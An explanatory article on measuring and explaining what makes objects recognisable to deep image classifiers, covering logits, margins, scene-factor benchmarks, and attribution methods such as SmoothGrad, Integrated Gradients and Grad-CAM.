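# Explaining which visual features make an object recognisable to a deep image classifier

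## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "sports car", "tabby cat" or "shovel". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. Because no programmer specifies what a car looks like, nobody can directly look up which visual features a trained network uses to recognise one, or why it recognises some cars from some angles and misses others.

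Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) report a clear case of a miss in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*. They took a plain 3D model of a car from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, and made pictures of it from three viewpoints under different lighting. Three well-known classifiers got the class wrong in all three pictures, and a fourth got it wrong in one. The researchers then kept the car's geometry the same and used a procedure that adjusted its surface colours until a chosen classifier recognised the car. Each of the four classifiers gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.97 in every view of the car with the surface made for that classifier.

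Repainting the car kept its form but added a door handle and other door details to a surface that had been nearly blank. Pestana and colleagues suggest that the procedure filled in high-level features that the car had lacked. That is plausible, but the new paint also changed the colours and the fine pattern over the whole body, and any of these changes could have made the car more recognisable to the classifier. The door handle stands out to people because they know what door handles are.

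The property that changed is the car's recognisability. An object's recognisability is how reliably a given classifier assigns it the correct class across views, lighting and backgrounds. Explaining it requires some knowledge of how the classifier gets from the picture to the class.

### From pixels to probabilities

The classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, often one that replaces negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The photographs usually come from ImageNet,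 whose standard version has about 1.3 million of them in 1,000 classes.

The last layer puts out one number per class, the logit. Logits are raw scores, and they can be negative or larger than one. A final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The probability that a classifier gives a class is its confidence in that class.

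Confidence in a class can change even when its logit does not. Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a picture the logits 4 for car, 3 for minivan and 1 for toaster. Its confidence in "car" is about 0.71. Now suppose the picture changes so that the minivan logit drops to 1 while the car logit stays at 4. Confidence in "car" rises to 0.91, although the evidence for a car, as measured by the logit, is the same. The margin, which is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, grows from 1 to 3. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to show what a network had learned about a class. They maximised the class's logit rather than its confidence, because an image can reach high confidence just by lowering the other logits. When they tried maximising confidence, the images were less distinct.

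### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All four classifiers in the car experiment are convolutional networks. Their early layers consist of filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large values at vertical edges that run from bright to dark, wherever they occur in the picture. Each layer has many filters (64 in the first layer of the network that Simonyan and colleagues trained), so its output is a stack of maps, each showing where one pattern appears. The next layer's filters slide over that stack and respond to combinations of these patterns. The network shrinks the maps along the way, so later filters cover more of the original picture. In the classic design, the network ends with a few layers in which every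 output depends on every input, and the last of these produces the logits.

Convolutional networks go back to the 1980s, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group published one that read handwritten digits. They became the dominant design for image recognition after 2012. That year, a convolutional network had an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, while the runner-up had 26.1% (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*).

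The other main design is the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. It cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second, learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also adds one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, which doesn't represent any patch. The sequence then passes through the transformer layers (12 in the smallest version). In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, and the network computes the weights afresh for every picture. After the last transformer layer, the class token summarises the whole picture, and an output layer computes the logits from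 it.

The designs differ in how many assumptions about pictures are built into them. In a convolutional network, every filter covers a small neighbourhood and applies the same weights everywhere, so a pattern that moves in the picture also moves in the feature map. A vision transformer has little of this built in. Its self-attention can relate a wheel to a roof in the first layer, but it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy when training data are scarce. With ImageNet alone and little regularisation, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million training images, the transformers matched or beat them.

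### The gradient with respect to the image

Much of the work on explaining classifiers rests on one mathematical object, and it is a simple one. Take a picture $I_0$ and the logit for "car". For each of the 150,528 input numbers, ask how fast the logit would change if that number rose a little while the others stayed put. The list of answers is the gradient of the logit with respect to the image:

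$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues explain the gradient's role by starting with a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel, which is the same for every picture. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one picture, and the weights of that function are given by the gradient. If the gradient at some pixel is 2, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. The approximation is much less informative about large changes, such as deleting a wheel.

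Back-propagation computes all these slopes in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to find slopes for the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture is treated as the variable.

If the picture is drawn from a 3D scene by differentiable rendering, a process that gradients can pass through, the chain rule also gives the slope of the logit with respect to the object's surface colours $T$: $\partial S_c/\partial T = (\partial S_c/\partial I)(\partial I/\partial T)$. Pestana and colleagues used this slope to repaint their car, changing its colours in the direction that raised the logit.

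### Salience for people, saliency for classifiers

Simonyan and colleagues displayed the gradient as an image, bright where its magnitude is large, and called the result a class saliency map. In vision science, "saliency map" already meant a map that predicts where people look, and the two meanings are still confused.

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes the classic model of the older kind. The model measures how much each place in a picture differs from its surroundings by subtracting a coarse version of the image from a finer one. It does this at six pairs of scales, which gives six contrast maps for intensity, twelve for colour (six for red against green and six for blue against yellow) and twenty-four for orientation (six for each of four edge directions). It then gives more weight to maps with a few strong peaks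 than to maps with many similar ones, adds them all into a single map, and selects the peaks in order of strength. In one street scene, it selects an orange telephone box first because of its colour contrast, although nothing in the model represents telephone boxes. The computation is meant to run before any object recognition starts.

Newer models of human attention learn from recordings of it, and they predict it much better. On a benchmark reported in *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis* (2025), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 1998 model scores 0.54 and the deep network DeepGaze IIE scores 0.88. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) finds that the four deep networks it tested mainly track distance from the centre of the frame, where people tend to look anyway, while the two classical detectors it tested track local differences in brightness.

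A classifier's saliency map is an attribution (a number given to each pixel, region or surface point for its part in the classifier's output) drawn as an image. It does not depend on what a human viewer notices. A dull patch of road can have a high attribution for "car" if the network has learned to associate roads with cars, while the orange telephone box may have an attribution of zero.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) measured how far networks and people differ in the features they use, by comparing gradient maps from 84 networks with human maps. Players of an online game made the human maps by marking the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. They marked animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. On a scale where 100% is the agreement between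 two halves of the players, the network closest to people scored 38%, and the network that classified most accurately scored 22%. About half of the networks scored no higher than the average of all the human maps, which is mostly a blob in the middle. These figures assume that a gradient map fairly records what a network uses, which is open to doubt, so some of the gap between networks and people may come from the gradient maps.

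The human side of that comparison isn't salience in the 1998 sense either, because the parts of an image that catch a person's eye can differ from the parts that let them name the object. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the regions players marked help people recognise the object significantly more than the regions that stand out by contrast.

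"Attention" can mislead in a similar way. In a vision transformer, it means the weights of a mixture. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* that, in earlier studies, such mechanisms in pure vision models selected different regions than people do and predicted human selection less well than gradient-based maps.

### Texture cues and texture maps

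"Texture" is more confusing, because both of its meanings appear in the same experiments. In research on perception, texture is a kind of visual evidence. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines it as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. The paper distinguishes it from shape, which covers the outline of an object and the contours of its parts, and from colour, which doesn't depend on layout or pattern. A texture cue is texture in this sense. In *A Parametric Spectral Model for Texture-Based Salience*, Terzić, Krishna and du Buf show an image in which one region has the same average brightness and colour as its surroundings and differs only in pattern. A texture-based detector finds the region, but a colour-based one misses it.

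In computer graphics, a texture, or texture map, is an image wrapped around a 3D model to colour its surface. It can hold wood grain, plain grey, a company logo or a painted door with a handle. The model is a mesh of small flat faces. Two coordinates, u and v, link each point on the mesh to a point in the image, where the rendering program looks up the colour. A cruder variant stores one colour at each corner of the mesh. The method of Pestana and colleagues works with either.

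In the rendered picture, a dark line painted along the edge of a car door looks much like a real gap in the bodywork, and the classifier receives only the picture. By the definitions of Burgert and colleagues, that line is local shape. An optimised texture, meaning a texture map adjusted by gradient steps until a classifier recognises the object better, may therefore work by supplying shape, colour or texture cues, or some mixture. Researchers have long disputed whether convolutional networks depend mainly on texture cues. Calling the changed part a texture does not make the repainted car evidence that they do.

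### Where, what kind, and which change

"Which features make this object recognisable?" contains three questions, and they call for different experiments.

One question is where in the image the evidence for a classification lies. Attribution methods locate it by scoring pixels or regions, either from gradients or by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus did.

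The question can also be about which kind of feature the classifier relies on, such as shape, texture or colour. To test this, the experimenter weakens one kind of cue across the whole image and measures how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues shuffle patches to break up shape, smooth the image to remove texture, and convert it to grey to remove colour.

The last question is which change to the object would make it more recognisable. The procedure is to search for that change by adjusting the object's surface step by step along the gradient, then test the result in views and settings that the search did not use.

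An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of heatmaps for bird species, which look almost identical because they usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. They do not show whether the classification depended on a colour, a pattern or the form of a body part. Conversely, if a classifier loses accuracy without colour, that does not show whether it used the colour of the car or of the road.

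Unlike the other questions, the question about changes concerns pictures that don't exist yet. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drone that has to find its landing pad. An engineer might paint the pad bright yellow, but that choice is based on how humans find things, so the paper uses an optimiser to design the surface instead. The resulting pattern may strongly raise the network's output for the correct class and still resemble nothing in the training photographs. In that case, the pattern reveals something the network responds to, but not necessarily what it relies on to recognise an ordinary landing pad or car.

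## Measuring how recognisable an object is

Viewpoint and distance strongly affect a classifier's output, so their effects can be mistaken for those of a surface feature. For example, if a classifier misses a plain car but recognises it after a repaint, and the camera was closer for the second picture, the shorter distance alone could explain the change. Before looking for the responsible feature, researchers therefore need to measure how recognisable the object is, using a defined quantity and a defined set of views.

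Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, gave an early idea of how large these effects are. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects from road traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, got 83% of the pictures right when each object appeared in 36 ordinary views. When the researchers drew each object's rotation and position at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of the pictures for the median object. From a pose that the network recognised, a forward or backward tilt of about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

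Objects in odd poses can still be recognisable. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited viewing time clearly outperformed five vision networks.

But neither 83% nor 3% is "the" recognisability of a school bus. The random poses included buses lying on their roofs and buses far from the camera, which a driver seldom meets. The number depends on which scenes go into it. Let $\theta$ stand for everything in the scene apart from the object: camera, light and background. If the scenes come from a distribution $D$, the recognisability of an object of class $c$ is

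$$R = P_{\theta \sim D}(\text{the classifier ranks } c \text{ first}).$$

### Accuracy, confidence, logit and margin

$R$ is accuracy over views, which is ultimately what most users care about. It is poorly suited to finding features, though, because it counts every picture as either right or wrong. A painted door handle might raise the score for "car" from far below "truck" to just below it without changing accuracy. A trivial further change might then put "car" ahead and seem responsible for the whole improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this problem in experiments on language models, and the argument also applies to images.

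Confidence varies smoothly, but near 0 and 1, large differences in the logit produce only small differences in confidence. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. If a car already has a confidence of 0.99, making it more recognisable can raise the confidence by at most 0.01.

The logit has no such ceiling, but it also has no fixed zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount differs from picture to picture. Two classifiers could therefore give the same probabilities for every picture, while the same change to a picture raises the car logit in one and lowers it in the other.

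The margin removes the shared amount by subtraction:

$$m_c(\theta) = S_c(\theta) - \max_{k \neq c} S_k(\theta).$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size says by how much.

Suppose a picture has logits of 4.0 for "car", 3.0 for "truck" and 0 for "other". The car's confidence is $e^{4}/(e^{4}+e^{3}+e^{0})$, or about 0.72, and its margin is 1.0. A new surface changes the logits to 4.5, 3.8 and 0. The car's logit rises by 0.5 but the truck's rises by 0.8, so confidence in "car" drops to about 0.66 and the margin to 0.7. Someone who looked only at the car's logit would think the new surface was an improvement.

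Here confidence and margin change in the same direction, but when there are many classes, confidence can be low even if the margin is large. If the correct class has a logit of 3 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the margin is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. With 999 other classes at 0, the margin is still 3 but the confidence is 0.02, because the other classes' small probabilities add up.

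The margin can rise just because a rival's logit fell, as in the earlier minivan example, and damage to the picture can cause that. Suppose a network confidently calls a car a truck, and someone blurs the picture until all the logits move closer together. The car's margin may climb from −5 to −1 although the picture now contains less evidence of a car. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits for this reason. Raw margins are also hard to compare between networks, since doubling every logit doubles the margin without changing any decisions.

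### Which scene factors move the margin

*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) used the margin to find out which properties of a scene matter most. Its dataset, also called MAPS, has 2,618 realistic meshes from 560 ImageNet classes, more meshes and classes than earlier controlled 3D benchmarks had. Users can render any mesh and set nine scene factors: the camera's azimuth (its direction around the object), elevation, distance and roll; the light's azimuth, elevation and power; and the plain background's hue and saturation.

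Before measuring sensitivity, the researchers checked that each mesh was recognisable. A search program rendered six scenes at a time, ranked them by the probability the network gave the correct class, and moved its sampling towards the better ones, repeating this until the network ranked the correct class first. Unlike the searches used to optimise surfaces, it needed no gradients. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 recognised 2,605 of the 2,618 meshes in at least one scene, the convolutional network ResNet-50 recognised 2,604, and AlexNet, a much older convolutional network, recognised 2,581. The search took a median of only seven rounds for ViT-B/16.

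All three networks failed to recognise five of the meshes. Most of these were long, thin objects, such as a bullet train and a chain. The researchers had scaled every mesh so that its furthest point lay 0.5 units from its centre, and at that scale a train covers very few pixels even at the minimum camera distance of 1 unit. When they let the camera come closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

A successful search shows that a good view of an object exists, which is far from showing that a network recognises the object reliably. Scarves were the extreme case in the main experiment, where none of the networks classified one correctly in any of the sampled pictures.

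That experiment used 100 of the 560 classes and 20 networks, 15 of them convolutional and 5 transformers. For each mesh, the researchers rendered 5,000 scenes chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts the range of every factor into as many slices as there are samples and draws one value from each slice, so it covers each range evenly without rendering every combination. Then, for each pair of network and mesh, they fitted a linear regression of the margin on the scene factors:

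$$\tilde m = \sum_j \beta_j \tilde\theta_j + \varepsilon.$$

The tildes mean that each quantity has been rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient $\beta_j$ of −0.5 would mean that raising factor $j$ by one standard deviation lowers the margin by half a standard deviation. Circular factors enter the regression as a sine and a cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. A second regression added squared terms and products of pairs of factors.

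Camera distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear regression, and the margin shrank as the camera moved away. Roll, background saturation and elevation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting factors had weaker ones. The importance of elevation became clear only in the second regression, because the margin falls steeply at both very high and very low viewing angles, and a straight line fitted to that curve is nearly flat. Distance and elevation were among the top three factors for all 20 networks, regardless of ImageNet accuracy.

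Galella and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has too few photographs from such distances and angles. This is plausible, but they did not count the photographs. Distance also removes detail, since an object at 8 units covers roughly one sixty-fourth of the pixels it covers at 1 unit. Some of the lost margin probably reflects this lost detail, which no choice of training photographs would restore.

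The ranking also depends on the range each factor covered. If the camera had moved only between 1 and 2 units, distance would presumably have had a smaller coefficient. Because the researchers rescaled the margins separately for each network and mesh, the coefficients measure how much each factor matters relative to the others, not how many pictures a network gets wrong.

Classifiers with equal accuracy can differ in their sensitivity to visual features. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks, both classify about 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, and their average accuracy on the MAPS renderings also matches. But background saturation and light power affect the two networks to markedly different degrees. An explanation that fits one network may therefore fail for the other, even on the same object.

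### Surface texture and other training data

MAPS does not vary the surfaces of its meshes, so it cannot show whether repainting an object affects recognition more or less than moving the camera back. Another limitation is that all 20 networks were trained only on ImageNet.

*PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) describes PUG:ImageNet, a dataset that does vary the surface. It contains 88,328 pictures of 724 objects from 151 classes, rendered with a video-game engine, and changes one factor at a time. A ResNet-50 that scores 81.5% on ImageNet photographs scored 36% when size varied and 27% when texture varied. All eleven models tested were less accurate when texture varied than when size varied, including several trained on far more data than ImageNet. So the surface can matter at least as much as apparent size over the ranges that this dataset covers.

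Lighting gave the lowest accuracy of any factor in PUG:ImageNet, between 3% and 19%, but was a weak factor in MAPS. The most likely reason is that the two datasets vary the light differently. They also use different measures. PUG:ImageNet reports accuracy when only the light changes, while MAPS reports the light's share of influence when everything changes together. Alcorn and colleagues found low accuracy under bright, medium and dark light alike. The typical gap between the most different settings was 2.29 percentage points, which is large relative to the typical accuracy of 3.09%. Their result shows that better light does not make up for a bad pose, but it leaves open how much light matters when the pose is good.

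Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two factors combine. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, found that a ResNet-18 was generally very good at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at the same zoom in front of one well-lit mountain scene. They also tested whether results on renderings hold for photographs. For each of several objects, they picked five renderings that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong, rebuilt the scenes in a real room and photographed them. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

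In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested eleven models, including CLIP, which was trained on more than 400 million captioned images. They trained each model further on objects in standard settings, then varied one factor at a time on objects it had not seen. Average accuracy was 83% before any factor was varied. It fell by 50 percentage points when the pose changed, 22 when the background changed and 20 when the size changed, but only 3 when the colour of the light changed. CLIP's accuracy fell by 51 points when the pose changed, so its much larger training set had not solved the problem. The extra training on standard poses may have increased these losses, but CLIP had comparable losses without it.

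Newer models still show this pattern in a related task. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that models including DINOv3 and SigLIP2 typically get worse at marking out objects as the viewpoint moves away from the reference views.

### A protocol for comparing two surfaces

To find out whether a new surface makes an object more recognisable, an experimenter can proceed as follows.

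1. **Fix the classes.** Decide which labels count as correct before looking at any results, because ImageNet has separate classes for sports cars, convertibles and minivans. Keep the list of rivals the same throughout. Removing a rival can only raise the margin or leave it unchanged. The study of unusual poses let people and networks choose between two names, so guessing would have scored 50%, against 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

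2. **Sample the views.** Choose ranges for the camera, light and background that suit the intended use, and vary all the factors together. A surface for a parked car needs many distances and few views from below. Render both surfaces in exactly the same scenes and subtract the margins scene by scene, so that differences in camera position cancel out.

3. **Hold out views for testing.** Set some scenes aside before designing or choosing the surface. A random subset shows whether the gain extends to new views of the same kind. Leaving out a whole band of elevations or distances is a harder test, and it shows whether the gain survives outside the range that shaped the surface.

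4. **Report the margin and its spread.** Give accuracy and the two underlying logits as well. An average alone can mislead badly: if one surface has a margin of 2 in every view, and another has 6 in half the views and −2 in the rest, both average 2, but the classifier recognises the first object every time and the second only half the time.

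## Finding the important regions from gradients and activations

The margin measures how well a classifier recognises an object in a picture, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture the classifier relies on. One way to find those parts is to use the network's gradients and its activations, which are the values its layers compute between the pixels and the logits. This requires access to the network's weights, but most of the methods need only one forward and one backward pass per picture.

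### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues displayed as a saliency map. Each pixel has three gradient values, one per colour channel, and the map usually shows the largest magnitude.

A feature can be essential to a classification and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has only one input:

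$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, and from there on it stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, even though the output would drop to 0 if the input did. An image classifier can saturate in the same way. If a car's wheels are so clear that slightly more or less contrast makes no difference to the logit, they will be dark on the gradient map, even if deleting them would change the class.

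Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, describe an early remedy, SmoothGrad, which dates from 2017 and averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I+\epsilon_k}.$$

Each $\epsilon_k$ is random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that the user chooses, so SmoothGrad averages the slope over a neighbourhood of the picture. In the one-input network at $x = 2$, noise with $\sigma = 1$ pushes about 16% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, and SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With $\sigma = 0.2$ it gives practically zero. SmoothGrad helps with speckle, but it overcomes saturation only if the noise is strong enough to move a fair share of the copies out of the flat region.

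The plain gradient is the right choice for questions about small changes to the input. SmoothGrad suits the same questions when a single map is too noisy to read, but it requires $n$ backward passes.

### Integrated Gradients

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path is a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black picture, to the real picture $x$. If $F$ is the output to explain, the attribution of input number $i$ is

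$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program makes a series of blends between the baseline and the picture, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the picture minus the baseline.

For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. An approximation with 5 evenly spaced blends gives 0.8, and one with 25 gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%.

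Users can check the error because the attributions must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. However, a correct total does not guarantee that each attribution is correct. An attribution of 0.3 means that the method credits this input with contributing 0.3 to the difference in output between the baseline and the picture. Attributions can also be negative.

The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at every black pixel, so pure black tyres get zero attribution, however much the network depends on them. A mid-grey baseline does the same to bodywork of the same grey. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, including the average training image, random training images and a blurred copy of the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a score near zero,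 so that the attributions describe the picture and not the baseline.

Comparing two surfaces justifies an exception to that rule. Completeness holds for any baseline, so a picture of the plain car can be the baseline for a picture of the repainted car in the same scene. The attributions then divide the gain in recognisability among the changed pixels, and unchanged pixels get zero. Blends of the two pictures also look like cars with fainter paint, whereas blends with black look like underexposed photographs.

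Integrated Gradients is a good choice when the user wants signed, pixel-level shares that add up, and can defend a baseline.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. They use the last convolutional layer, where each channel (one map in the layer's stack) responds to a fairly complex pattern but still has a spatial layout. If $A^k$ is channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in its grid, then

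$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The first formula averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight. The second multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative cells to zero. A program then enlarges the small grid $L$ to the size of the picture.

Take a layer with two channels of 2 by 2 cells. The first is active only in the top left corner and has a mean gradient of 0.8. The second is active only in the bottom right corner and has a mean gradient of −0.5. Then

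$$0.8\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ } \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right corner counts against the class, but on the final map it looks like the two empty corners. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects, and their maps located objects less well without it. However, the negative cell may explain why a classifier misses a car. Leaving out the ReLU and drawing positive and negative cells in two colours keeps that information.

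Grad-CAM's main strength is that it separates classes. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" covers only the cat, while the pixel-level maps that Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with looked almost the same for both animals. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, 56.5% of the boxes from Grad-CAM were wrong, against 61.1% from the input gradient. Grad-CAM is a sensible first choice for finding which object, or which large part of it, supports the class in a convolutional network.

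The same paper introduces Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version that multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map. On the cat, it highlights the stripes and the pointed ears. This fine detail needs some caution because it comes from the pixel-level map, which is almost the same for "cat" and "dog".

### Newer variants and the size of a cell

Averaging the gradient over a whole channel can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong region. Suppose the first channel's mean gradient of 0.8 comes from a gradient of 3.2 in the top right corner and zero everywhere else. The channel is active only in the top left, where a small change would not affect the logit. Grad-CAM still gives that corner a score of 0.8, while HiResCAM, a variant from 2020, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives it 0. The two methods agree when the layer feeds directly into global average pooling, as the last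 block of a ResNet does, because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a channel.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gradients of all channels into one matrix, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. It uses singular value decomposition to extract the strongest one to three patterns from this matrix and uses them as weights. It then combines the resulting map with one from an earlier layer that has a finer grid.

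The finer grid matters because a map cannot show detail smaller than a cell. In a 224-by-224 picture, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. A door handle and the keyhole beside it can easily share a cell, and no choice of weights can then separate them. This limit is hard to see in the enlarged map because interpolation turns the coarse cells into smooth blobs.

As a rule of thumb, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the map's peak may miss a part that covers fewer than about four grid cells. A part that fills a fraction $\rho$ of the picture covers about $\rho N$ cells of an $N$-cell grid. A car wheel 32 pixels across covers about three cells of a 14-by-14 grid and less than one cell of a 7-by-7 grid. Doubling the distance to the car divides these numbers by four, so maps of far views are less precise than maps of near ones.

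They tested the rule by checking how often the peak of a map fell inside the target, in photographs of everyday objects and in brain scans with small tumours:

| Method | Peak on the object, photographs | Peak on the tumour, brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 89.0% | 19.9% |
| HiResCAM | 91.4% | 25.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 94.7% | 43.3% |

Pituitary tumours were the hardest to locate, covering an average of only 0.9 cells of the deepest layer. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside them in 1.3% of the scans and SVD-Fusion CAM's in 27.7%. In the photographs, adding the finer layer gained 21 percentage points for objects that covered less than 5% of the picture, but 1 point for those that covered more than 35%.

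A peak on the object does not prove that the network uses the object, because the network may be using the road. When the researchers instead restored the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how fast the class score recovered, SVD-Fusion CAM and HiResCAM were statistically indistinguishable on the photographs. SVD-Fusion CAM is better at finding small targets, but it has not been shown to identify more accurately what the classifier uses.

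Using an earlier layer alone rarely works well because, although its grid is finer, its channels respond to simpler patterns. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at separating classes as they moved towards the early layers of a ResNet.

### Logit, confidence or margin

Each of these methods explains a single number, and a different number gives a different map. Selvaraju and colleagues explain the logit, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain the probability. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the correct class's logit and $g_r$ that of its nearest rival. The gradient of the margin is then $g_c - g_r$. If there are only two classes, the gradient of the confidence is

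$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial I} = p_c(1 - p_c)(g_c - g_r),$$

which is the margin's gradient times a factor. The factor is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so gradients of confidence nearly vanish in the pictures that the classifier recognises best. With more classes, every other class contributes in proportion to its probability.

If wheels raise the logits of "car" and "truck" equally, they are bright on the logit map and dark on the margin map. The logit map highlights whatever looks like a car to the network, including features that trucks share, while the margin map highlights the features that led the network to choose "car" over "truck".

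For recognisability, the margin is usually the better output to explain, for the same reasons that make it the better measure.

When explaining the margin with Integrated Gradients, one should keep the same rival along the whole path, because the nearest rival can change from one blend to the next. With a fixed rival and the same baseline, the margin's attributions equal those of the "car" logit minus those of the "truck" logit. In Grad-CAM, the subtraction must come before the ReLU, which would otherwise remove the negative evidence from both maps.

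### Attention weights

Vision transformers already contain numbers that look like an attribution, the attention weights with which each layer mixes the patch vectors. A simple map averages these weights over all $L$ layers and over the $H$ heads, the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the formula for vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text:

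$$\text{Attn}_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,i}.$$

Here $i$ is an image patch and $t$ is the piece of text to explain. In a classifier, the class token replaces $t$.

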